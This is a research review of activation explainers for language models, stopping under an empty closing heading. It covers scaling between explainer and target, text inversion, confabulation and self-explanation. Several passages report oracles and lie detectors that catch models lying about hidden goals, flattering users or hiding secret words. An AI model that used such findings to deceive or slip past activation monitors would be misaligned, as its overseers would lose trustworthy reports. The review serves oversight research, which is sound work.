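Researchers who develop oracles accept that text inversion and invented details are problems. They respond mainly with tests where neither the text nor general knowledge contains the answer. One is the secret-word test, where the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained was right about a fifth of the time. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of explainer, trained to write descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation. Without further training, these explainers named the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions in twelve fine-tuned models. An explainer that was only guessing would rarely have named the right word.

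Another is the test with invented people, if the facts are shuffled so that guessing from a name doesn't help. The more broadly trained oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did better on it, though most of their answers were still wrong. The near-total failure of the earlier explainers was therefore partly due to their training.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some poor results come from how researchers score the answers. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. When asked whether a target model was flattering the user, one oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But its AUC was 0.83, meaning that 83% of the time it gave "Yes" a higher score for a randomly chosen flattering answer than for a randomly chosen honest one. The oracle therefore had relevant information that its stated answers didn't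 reflect. Scoring doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, though, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC on their version of the task and got only 0.60, using a larger model and 20 prompts.

Bauer and colleagues found that asking the same question repeatedly helps to identify guesses. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 47% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only cases where at least eight answers agreed, 94% of the answers were right, but only 19% of the cases remained. This method filters out random guesses but would miss a guess like "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz, which the explainer would probably repeat every time.

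An oracle can also distinguish lies from honest answers without seeing the text. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), eight targets had hidden goals that they denied having. An oracle's scores separated these lies from honest answers about other goals with an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 2% of honest answers, the oracle caught 6% of one target's lies and between 13% and 99% of the lies from each of the other seven.

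Another control compares an explanation with one written for a similar but different input. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If both explanations mention only a loan, neither helps a reader decide who lent the book. The tested explanations did contain details that distinguished similar inputs, so they depended on the particular activation. But the inputs also differ as texts, so this control can detect generic guessing but not text inversion, where an explanation only recovers the input text.

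Bauer and colleagues therefore included a test with identical words from different contexts, and their improved training raised oracles' scores on it. They also found that an oracle given activations from 50 tokens did better than an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text at explaining why the target was about to change its approach (2.10 out of 5). Given only the last token's activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

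However, they also briefly tried training a model in the same way on the text alone, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider this run too uncertain to count as strong evidence. The result is plausible because a copy of the target can read the same text and compute much the same activations itself. If it holds, an oracle would add little when people monitor a model whose text they can read. It could still show which activations contain a piece of information, or help to audit a fine-tuned model whose knowledge differs from the oracle's.

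A more practical test is whether explanations help predict what the target will do. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent predicts how a target's behaviour would change under an altered prompt, and can call an oracle or a similar tool up to five times. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a finding that tools based on activations did not improve such predictions beyond what the target's written reasoning allowed. That finding doesn't cover targets that write out no reasoning.

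## Does quality fall as the explained model grows past the explainer?

If an explainer has to be stronger than its target, its explanations should get worse as the target grows to match it, and worse still once the target is larger. People who want to use models to oversee other models have a reason to hope this doesn't happen. One participant in a discussion under *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* hopes that overseers can have far fewer parameters than frontier systems, because smaller overseers would be less likely to develop strange properties themselves.

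A fair test changes the size of one model and keeps the other fixed. OpenAI did this with GPT-2-era targets of different sizes, but all of them were much smaller than the explainer, GPT-4. If both models grow together, a steady score could mean that size doesn't matter, or that the effects of a harder target and a better explainer cancel out.

The models that vary should also come from one family, because two companies' models differ in much more than size. Researchers should read each target at the same relative depth, train every explainer on the same texts and questions, and use one scorer. They should also run each explainer without activations as a control, because larger explainers guess better. *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, from May 2026, comes closest to such a test, although it doesn't meet several of these conditions.

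### How a 4-billion-parameter model reads a larger one

The researchers give the target a text of at most 64 tokens and save a single activation, which for Llama 3.1 8B comes from layer 27 of 32. This activation has 4,096 numbers, while their main explainer, Qwen3-4B, has a width of 2,560. The adapter first uses a linear map to turn the activation into eight vectors of the explainer's width. It also learns 64 other vectors in training, one for each token the text could have contained. These start out the same for every input, collect information from the eight vectors through attention, and then go into the explainer's input.

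Training has two stages. In the first, the explainer stays frozen while the adapter learns to produce vectors that let the explainer write out the original text. In the second, the adapter continues training alongside a LoRA (a set of small trainable matrices that modify the frozen explainer) on about 950,000 questions and answers about the texts. The texts come from Wikipedia, news, scientific abstracts, film reviews, tweets and requests to chatbots. A question might ask who directed a film or what a message is mainly about. Qwen3-14B wrote the questions and answers from the texts, but the explainer never receives the texts themselves.

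The validation loss measures how well the explainer predicts the reference answer *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ to a question outside its training data:

*L* = −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | activation, question, earlier tokens of the answer)

A lower loss is better. A loss of *L* means that the explainer typically gives each correct token a probability of e^(−*L*), so a loss of 1.679 corresponds to about 19%. The researchers also had the explainers answer 1,500 test questions in writing and compared these answers with the reference answers. Their measures included ROUGE-L, which counts words that the two answers share in the same order, and BERTScore, which compares the answers' meaning using vectors from another language model.

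### Larger targets were not harder to read

With Qwen3-4B as the explainer for every target, the results were:

| Target | Validation loss | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.679 | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.639 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.659 | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 1.584 | 0.299 | 0.377 |

Explanations were best for the largest target, which has more than eight times as many parameters as the explainer, and worst for the smallest, which is the same size as the explainer. This is the opposite of what one would expect if explanations failed once the target outgrew the explainer.

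The table is weaker evidence that larger targets are easier to read. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, so differences between families can outweigh a moderate difference in size. Yi is the only target from its family, so its advantage may have little to do with its 34 billion parameters. The paper also doesn't report which layers the researchers used for Gemma and Yi. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, middle-to-late layers gave the best results, so a well-chosen layer could account for part of a target's lead.

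The cleanest comparison is between the two Gemma models, one the same size as the explainer and the other three times as large. The loss was 0.020 lower for the larger model, well above the standard deviation of about 0.001 across five training runs with different random seeds. The written answers were equally good within the test's error. Tripling the target's size therefore seems not to have made the explanations worse.

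A larger target may even represent some things more distinctly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes detectors that learn to separate honest from deceptive answers using a model's activations. Across Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, larger models yielded stronger detectors, which the paper attributes to richer internal representations. However, classifying an answer as honest or deceptive is much easier than describing an activation in words.

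### Larger explainers read the same target better

The researchers also fixed the target, Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27, and varied the explainer within the Qwen3 family.

| Explainer | Validation loss | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.296 | 0.388 |

The researchers say in the text that the 8B explainer does worse than the 4B one on all measures of the written answers, but their table shows it ahead on three of the four measures and behind by 0.001 on BERTScore. The improvement with size is therefore steadier than their description suggests.

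These results partly support the view that explainers should be strong, since the smallest explainer, at less than a tenth of the target's size, was clearly the worst. But the loss did not fall sharply around the target's size of 8 billion parameters, as it should if a model could read only targets weaker than itself. Each doubling of the explainer lowered the loss by about 0.10 between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, by 0.075 between 4 and 8 billion, and by 0.07 between 8 and 14 billion. The gains shrank gradually and continued past 8 billion, whereas the scores for descriptions written from examples levelled off.

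Some of the gain probably comes from better guessing rather than better reading of activations. Measuring how much would require running each explainer without activations, and the researchers report such a control for only one set-up. When they removed the adapter's output from a trained explainer, it still did fairly well on questions about sentiment or topic, but much worse on facts and summaries. So the activations supply information about the particular text, but this control isn't enough to tell whether larger explainers extract more of it.

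Scores on sentiment and topic barely changed with explainer size, while the largest explainer did best on facts and summaries. This pattern fits both explanations, because identifying facts requires reading the model's internals in more detail, but an explainer that knows more can also guess them more easily.

The 14B explainer had a further advantage because the same model wrote the reference answers, so it may have matched their style more closely than the other explainers could. Larger explainers also had larger adapters, because an adapter's size depends on the explainer's width. Both problems affect the comparison of targets less, because the explainer and the reference answers stay the same in that comparison.

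### The cost of using an outside explainer

A copy of the target model should explain it better than an outside model of the same ability, because the copy doesn't need to convert between two sets of directions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats this advantage as a consequence of architecture, not as evidence that a model has a distinct way of examining itself. The results in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* suggest that a good adapter removes most of the outside model's disadvantage.

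Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of itself scored 0.012 higher on ROUGE-L than Qwen3-4B's explanations of it (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022) and 0.010 higher on BERTScore (about zero to 0.020). Gemma 3 4B's explanations of itself scored 0.004 higher than the outside explainer's on one measure and 0.004 lower on the other, and both intervals include zero. Self-explanation and outside explanation were therefore about equally good for Gemma, and close for Llama even though the outside explainer had half as many parameters.

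Most of Llama's advantage came from questions about facts, on which its own copy had a ROUGE-L of 0.295, against 0.265 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was marginally ahead on sentiment, topic and summaries. A small error in converting the vector may turn one town into another without changing the general subject.

Doubling the outside explainer to 8 billion parameters raised its overall ROUGE-L from 0.274 to 0.283, nearly the 0.286 Llama scored when explaining itself, but it still trailed Llama by 0.011 in BERTScore. The 14B explainer scored higher than Llama on both measures, but the same doubt about its having written the answers applies here.

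The practical reason to use a small explainer is that it takes less compute to train. Training Gemma 3 12B to explain itself took 7.1 GPU-hours per pass through the data in the first stage and 26.5 in the second. Training Qwen3-4B to explain Gemma took 2.7 and 11.6, though its loss was 0.059 higher (1.659 instead of 1.600). The researchers save the target's activations in advance, so they don't have to keep the target in memory while they train the explainer. Saving that memory would matter more for a very large target than it did for Gemma.

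Researchers can also reuse most of an explainer for a new target. In one test, they kept the LoRA that Qwen3-4B had learned while explaining itself and trained only a new adapter for Llama. ROUGE-L fell from 0.274 to 0.257, and BERTScore from 0.369 to 0.346. The explainer's ability to answer questions about activations evidently carries over to a target twice its size, although each new target and each new layer needs its own adapter.

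All of these explainers were unreliable about details. The researchers had two language models score Qwen3-4B's explanations of itself from 0 to 5, using 50 answers to factual questions and 50 summaries. Of the factual answers, 64 to 70% scored at least 3 for topic, but only 24 to 30% did for detail. Of the summaries, 8 to 16% scored at least 3 for topic and 4 to 6% did for detail. When one text reported that Syria was pulling security forces out of parts of Lebanon, the explainer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. The size comparisons are therefore between explainers that usually get the subject roughly right and the specifics wrong. An explainer could become much less accurate about a larger target's finer distinctions without changing these averages much.

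### When explainer and target grow together

In SAEVerbalizer, from August 2026, Meng and colleagues tested explanations of SAE features instead of activations from particular texts. They insert a feature's direction into a copy of the target model and fine-tune the later layers to write the feature's label. The score is the percentage of new features whose explanation matches the Neuronpedia label, according to a judge model. The table gives results for three Gemma 3 models, each explaining its own features after training on 12,000 labels.

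| Depth of the layer | 1B | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 19.6 | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| About half | 18.7 | 29.4 | 39.4 |
| About two-thirds | 8.9 | 21.9 | 40.3 |
| About 85% | 3.9 | 11.2 | 24.5 |

At every depth, agreement rose with model size. But each model explained itself, so the explainer and target grew together, and the rise could come from either. The study therefore included no explainer smaller than its target.

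A second experiment helps separate the two causes. Meng and colleagues had the 27B explainer read features of the smaller models, using a linear map to convert directions from a smaller model's space to the explainer's. They trained the map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's on the same ordinary text. The layers they used were all about a quarter of the way through their models.

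For the 1B model's features, the 27B explainer agreed with 18.2% of the labels, only slightly more than the 1B model's own explainer (17.6%), despite being 27 times as large. For the 4B model's features, the 27B explainer agreed with 32.8% of the labels, less than the 4B model's own explainer (37.6%). For its own features, the 27B explainer agreed with 52.3%.

The 27B explainer did not do far better on the small models' features than their own explainers did, though it should have if explainer size had caused the rise in the table. This suggests that much of the rise came from the targets. With one explainer for all three targets, agreement rose from 18.2% to 32.8% to 52.3% as the target grew, which is again the opposite of what we'd expect if larger targets were harder to explain.

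Other explanations are possible. The map may lose information, as the drop for the 4B model suggests, and this could hide a benefit of the larger explainer. The 27B explainer had also trained on features of the 27B model, which gave it an advantage on that model. Each target also has a different autoencoder with different labels.

The labels also limit the test. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 features of the 27B model by hand and found that only 45 had a coherent pattern in their top examples, and only 23 of those had an accurate label. They therefore kept just the features whose labels fitted the examples well. This makes the score more trustworthy but removes the features that are hardest to put into words. If a larger model has more of these, the test leaves out much of what an explainer might fail to explain.

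### Few studies use a smaller explainer

Other work from 2026 mostly uses an explainer equal to the target model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start both parts of their explainer as copies of the target. They have applied the method to models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, so it can be used on a very capable target if the explainer is equally capable. The method as they describe it provides no evidence about how well a smaller explainer would do.

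*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such explainers still work after light fine-tuning of the target. The quality of the reconstructed activations fell noticeably only for the largest model. Explainers may therefore need retraining when their targets change, which could become a practical problem for large targets. The result does not show how the relative size of the explainer and target affects quality.

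Zhang and Xin (2026) report a negative result on the conversion step in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They tried without success to pass an intermediate reasoning state through a linear map from one Pythia model to another, for the second model to use. Using a state in a calculation is a different task from describing it, but the failure is still a reason not to assume that an adapter that carries the subject of a text also carries unfinished reasoning about it.

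### Concepts that the explainer lacks

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses questions about short texts that anyone who reads the text can answer. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers, so no question goes beyond what such a model can express. The first training stage also teaches the adapter to recover the text, which is the kind of text inversion that Bauer and colleagues count as a confound. A 34-billion-parameter model may encode the words "directed by Paul Cox" at least as plainly as a 4-billion-parameter model does, so a small explainer's ability to read them is only weak evidence that it can describe something only the larger model understands.

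Explainers can do well on other tasks too by staying close to the words in the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle had some success at identifying why a reasoning model changed its approach. By editing the text, the researchers found that the correct answers mostly restated keywords near where they had taken the activation.

A small explainer may be able to define a concept but not recognize instances of it, such as mistakes in proofs. If it worked from example texts, it would have to check the proofs itself. But if a larger target model has already detected a mistake and represents it, the explainer only has to connect that representation to the word "mistake", which may be fairly easy.

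The explainer may also lack the concept entirely. If the target has learned a distinction that mathematicians introduced only recently, or that no person has named, the small explainer has nothing to connect the representation to. It would probably name the nearest idea it has, in a description as fluent as a correct one. The blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found are different, because they came from the oracles' training and not from their size.

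There is some evidence that reading information from a model's activations can be easier than working it out from text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested three things that Qwen3-8B does not report well when asked about a text: the age group of a blog's author, the period a book dates from, and the native language of a person writing in English. They worded each question 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations therefore held information that the model didn't use in an ordinary answer, and an explainer of the same size could put some of it into words.

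Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. Researchers could therefore choose questions for a size test by finding ones that a strong model can answer from the text and a weak one can't. But Qwen3-8B evidently represented these properties even though it reported them badly, so researchers would also have to examine a small model's activations to find concepts it lacks.

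### An experiment that would test this

Researchers could take four sizes of model from one family and train every size to explain every other size, reading all targets at the same relative depth. They would then collect questions with known answers and sort them into easy ones, which both the smallest and the largest model can answer from the text, and hard ones, which only the largest can answer, such as whether a proof contains a mistake. For hard questions, probes should recover the answer from the largest model's activations but not from the smallest's. If a probe also recovers it from the smallest's, that model may have the concept but not report it.

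The explainers' training should not include any of the hard properties. An explainer trained on thousands of activations from faulty proofs can learn to write "mistake" whenever it receives that kind of vector, much as a probe would, without relating the vector to anything else it has learned. A second group of explainers could be trained on the hard properties to show how much that training helps.

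The quantity to measure is how much more a large explainer helps on hard questions than on easy ones. If *A* is accuracy on a target of fixed size, this is

(*A*(large, hard) − *A*(small, hard)) − (*A*(large, easy) − *A*(small, easy))

Suppose a large explainer correctly answers 80% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, while a small explainer answers 75% and 45%. The gap is 5 points on easy questions and 25 on hard ones, so the measure is 25 − 5 = 20 points. The subtraction removes much of the advantage a large explainer gets from better English and memory for facts, which should help on both kinds of question. A large explainer may also be better at guessing the hard answers, so each explainer would still need a run with activations from an unrelated text to measure this guessing.

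This would cover concepts that the small model can name but not apply. To test concepts it doesn't have at all, researchers could fine-tune the target to sort chess positions into two invented types, using a rule that no existing term describes, and then ask explainers what distinguishes the types. Neither a small model nor an unmodified copy of the target, which is as large as the target, would have the concept. If both failed equally, the cause would be the missing concept and not the explainer's size. If the unmodified copy could describe the rule in other words and the small model couldn't, size would matter even for a concept new to both explainers.

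## Does a model explain itself better than a larger outsider can?

A copy of the target model works with nearly the same vectors as the target. A larger outside model knows more and writes better, but the target's vectors have to be converted into a form it can use. If the copy's advantage outweighs the larger model's, it matters little that no stronger model is available to explain the target.

### Privileged access and the test for it

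Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, defines a model as having privileged access to itself if it explains itself more accurately than another model explains it, when both have the same resources for training and answering and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs. The explanations must also be causally tied to the model, so that they change when its behaviour does. (The essay is dated 2024 but discusses work from late 2025.)

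A model that has to predict its own answer to a question could work out the answer and report it. The condition on inputs and outputs removes this advantage, because an outsider that is allowed to run the model can get the answer too.

The usual test is more lenient. Researchers collect explanations of a target model *M*, train both a copy of *M* and an outside model *N* on them, and compare how well the two answer new questions about *M*. *N* normally can't run *M* while answering.

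A single comparison can mislead, because *N* may be worse at explaining any model. Researchers can correct for this by also having both models explain *N*. If *S*(*A*→*B*) is the score of *A* when it explains *B*, the average advantage of self-explanation is

½[*S*(*M*→*M*) − *S*(*N*→*M*) + *S*(*N*→*N*) − *S*(*M*→*N*)]

If one explainer is better at everything, one of the two differences rises and the other falls by about the same amount, so general ability mostly cancels out.

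### Training a model on facts about its own internals

Li and colleagues ran the test on questions about features, activations and inputs. For each question, they first found the right answer with an existing method.

| Question for the explainer | Where the right answer came from |
|---|---|
| What kind of input activates this direction? | Neuronpedia's label for an SAE feature |
| How would the output change if this activation replaced the original one? | Patching the activation into the target |
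| How would the answer change without the hint in the prompt? | Running the target without the hint |

They then fine-tuned each explainer to minimise

*L* = −𝔼 log *p*(*T*(*M*, *q*) | *q*)

where *q* is a question, *T*(*M*, *q*) is the right answer for the target *M*, and 𝔼 is the average over questions. The target stays fixed during training, so Li and colleagues accept that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

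For the feature questions, the target was Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B received each feature's direction through a linear map, with a separate map for each layer of the target. For 1,550 features that the explainers had not trained on, GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar each description was to the feature's Neuronpedia label. Li and colleagues also measured simulation scores for these features and for whole activations from web text, a kind of vector the explainers had not trained on. All scores are out of 100.

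| Explainer | Features, similarity to label | Features, simulation | Whole activations, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (self) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map starts random | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map pre-trained | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
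| Llama 3.1 8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The copy did far better than the larger outsider, a 70B model, on whole activations. The result on features depended on the map. With a pre-trained map, the 70B model was only 2.1 points behind the copy in similarity and tied with it in simulation.

The simulation result may be fairer, because the labels contain many mistakes. Li and colleagues read 100 of the copy's descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had rated as completely wrong. About 27% were clear errors by the explainer, while about 44% were rated wrong because the label was vague or incorrect. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than". The copy correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the label was about technical terms for algorithms. The labels had a simulation score of 43.3, slightly below the copy's.

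### How much comes from matching vectors

Llama 3 8B, a different model from Llama 3.1 8B, explained Llama 3.1 8B's features just as well as the copy did, so the target had no privileged access to its features relative to this sibling. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version did better than the copy, scoring 57.1 for similarity to the labels against the copy's 43.5 and Llama 3.1 8B's 34.5. Instruction tuning changed Gemma's vectors somewhat, but the ability it added evidently more than made up for that.

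Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the target's. They measured this resemblance as the dot product of the two models' activations at the same place in the same text. The resemblance was 97% for Llama 3 8B, 85% for the instruction-tuned Llama, 21% for the 70B model with its pre-trained map and 0.1% for Qwen. The four explainers' scores on whole activations fall in the same order.

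Four models are too few to establish a correlation, but the two versions of the 70B explainer come close to a controlled experiment. They had the same size, knowledge and training labels, and differed only in how the map was initialised. For one version, Li and colleagues pre-trained the map by running the larger and smaller models on the same web text and minimising the distance between the larger model's activations and the smaller model's converted ones. This raised similarity from 63.9 to 74.1 and the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so poor conversion had clearly been limiting the larger model's performance.

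The maps that Qwen and the 70B model learned were probably still a handicap. Both models described new features well, but on whole activations they did worse than simply looking up the most similar training feature and repeating its label. Their maps therefore probably work only for the kind of vector they were trained on. The 70B model had a further handicap because Li and colleagues trained it, including its map, with LoRA, whose updates leave little room to correct a random starting point. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, where outsiders had a more elaborate adapter and much more varied training, self-explanation was only slightly ahead.

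These results fit the view in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage follows from the architecture. Li describes much the same mechanism in the essay but counts it as a benefit, because an outsider needs training data to learn the conversion. The paper and the essay differ more about whether the advantage counts as introspection than about what causes it.

The copy needed much less training data than Qwen. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, the copy reached 71% of its final similarity to the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. On whole activations, the figures were 89% and 46%. This is a good reason to use a copy for anyone who has to pay for labels. But a map can be pre-trained without labels, using only text that both models can read. An outsider with a good map might therefore need far fewer labels than Qwen did, though Li and colleagues did not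 measure this.

### An advantage with no vectors to convert

Matching vectors can't explain the results on hints, because the explainer receives only text in that task. Li and colleagues gave the target multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and what that answer would be.

In the patching task, Li and colleagues gave the target a text such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers, and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict the result from the text and the inserted activation. The table gives the percentage of completely correct predictions for both tasks.

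| Target and task | Copy of the target | Other model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patching | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |

The "other model" is Llama for Qwen and Qwen for Llama. The copy scored higher in every comparison, by an average of 16.2 points on hints and 8.4 on patching, so general ability doesn't explain its advantage.

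A more likely reason is self-simulation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. It doesn't need to inspect how Qwen reached its answer. Llama would often answer differently, so this method works less well for it. The copy correctly predicted Qwen's new answer 90.6% of the time, and Llama did so 71.6% of the time.

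Simulation may also account for much of the advantage on patching. When Li and colleagues trained the copies without giving them the inserted activation, the copy of Qwen still scored 59.9 and the copy of Llama 45.2, both higher than the outsider that did receive it. Each copy therefore kept more than half of its lead without the activation.

Under Li's definition, this shouldn't count as privileged access, since an outsider that could run the target would get the same information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an even stricter standard from Song and colleagues, which requires a model to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. For hints, running the target once without the hint takes about as much computation as asking a copy, and it is always right.

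### Labels that the text gives away

A model's advantage over outsiders also has to come from access to its own internals, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* shows that a test can easily fail to require that access. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's own activations, showed the model examples from each group, and had it sort new sentences. The model succeeded, but a simple classifier did as well or better using only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them, so the model's success didn't show that it could read its activations. When *Can LLMs Introspect?* made the groups depend on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the models did little better than always choosing the larger group.

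They also re-examined a test in which a model reports whether someone has inserted a concept into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected a fair share of insertions and rarely gave false alarms. But both models also often reported an insertion when the prompt told them to be obsessed with the concept and nobody had changed their activations. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when given a separate option for interference through the prompt. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

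### A broader test that found no advantage

Hints are an artificial setting, because the researchers know in advance what might influence the answer. *Would this change your answer?* uses behaviour from more ordinary conversations. An AI investigator picks out something unexpected that a model did and edits the prompt until it finds a change that affects the behaviour. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

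Each investigation yields yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 23,944 such questions about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. They then tested the models on 1,497 new questions about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

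Llama and Qwen each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. All four trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8 or matched it, although Opus had no training on the questions and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model trained on its own behaviour, was at best about level with Opus. For predictions of this kind, a strong outside model that reads the text does as well as the model itself.

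The result conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found a clear advantage with the same pair of models. *Would this change your answer?* leaves the reason for the disagreement uncertain. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had also found no advantage on hints, using GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Alternatively, private information may help only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are more varied.

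Self-simulation suggests another reason. In the study by Li and colleagues, the target's answer was a single letter, which a copy can work out in one step. The randomNum mistake appears only in some responses, somewhere in a long text, and an explainer that must immediately say yes or no can't write out the response first. If the advantage comes from simulation, it should disappear in this kind of test. Nobody has yet varied the length of the behaviour while keeping everything else the same.

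### An advantage hidden by agreement

A comparison over all questions can also hide a real advantage. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One classifier used the model's own activations as it read the question, and the others used a different model's activations on the same question. On the full set of questions, the classifier using the model's own activations generally did no better than the best alternative.

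But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma and Llama usually fail on the same questions, signs that Gemma will fail also predict Llama's failures. So Ashuach and colleagues tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still had none on mathematical ones.

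Matching vectors can't explain this gap, since each classifier learned from scratch to read the activations it received. The advantage on facts also grew towards the later layers, as one would expect if the activations reflect whether the model has recalled the fact. Another model that reads only the question, however large, has no direct access to what the first model can recall, but it might get that information from the first model's activations if it received them through an adapter.

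The same masking could have affected *Would this change your answer?*. If most edits affect Qwen and Llama alike, each can predict the other's behaviour from its own. A better comparison would use only edits that change one model's behaviour but not the other's.

### Explanations that follow the model's own behaviour

Fine-tuning a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so its training labels gradually go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked whether the trained model then describes its old behaviour or its new one. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of the original Qwen3-8B and added a penalty for changes in behaviour:

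*L* = *L*(explanations) + *λ* · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

KL measures how far the current model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, so in some cases the correct explanation of the new model differed from that of the old one.

In those cases, the explanations fitted the new model 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for judgements about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and 63% for refusals of requests. The labels described only the original model, so the new model can't have learned this by copying them. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling.

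Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the old model better. The model's behaviour also drifted much further. During training on hints, its answers matched the original's about 54% of the time without the penalty and 86% with it. Guo and colleagues think coupling requires labels that match the current model's behaviour often enough. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched and collapsed at 60%. But when they varied the learning rate, some results conflicted with this account, and they consider it incomplete.

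A model can also learn to explain itself from another model's labels. Qwen trained only on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on just 53% of the examples, while the penalty kept its behaviour close to the original Qwen's. Its explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, but they did so only 69% of the time, instead of 88%.

In a control that bears directly on privileged access, Guo and colleagues trained a second model, starting from the original Qwen weights, to explain the already trained one. The second model was right 78.5% of the time, while the trained model was right about itself about 88% of the time. In the feature test, siblings did as well as the copy. Here a sibling with the same starting weights did worse on a task that involves no vectors, so the gap must come from something specific to the model that is answering.

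Self-simulation would produce this gap, since a model that works out an answer and reports it will report its own answer. Guo and colleagues have some evidence that models do roughly this. They moved activations between prompts at many layers and tokens, and measured how far each move shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The same internal steps seem to produce the answer and the explanation. Some correlation is unavoidable because the request for an explanation contains the original question, but that applies to both models.

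Coupling also extended to behaviour the model had learned elsewhere. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions about invented subjects, without explaining any of them. Qwen then explained its behaviour on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A version that hadn't been trained on the questions did no better than chance, but it hadn't received the same information, so this comparison doesn't meet Li's definition.

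Coupling between a model's explanations and its own behaviour is useful for monitoring, because the explanations can stay current as further training changes the model. But it can cause problems when a fine-tuned copy has to explain a fixed target. If the copy's behaviour has drifted, it may describe itself instead of the target where the two differ.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

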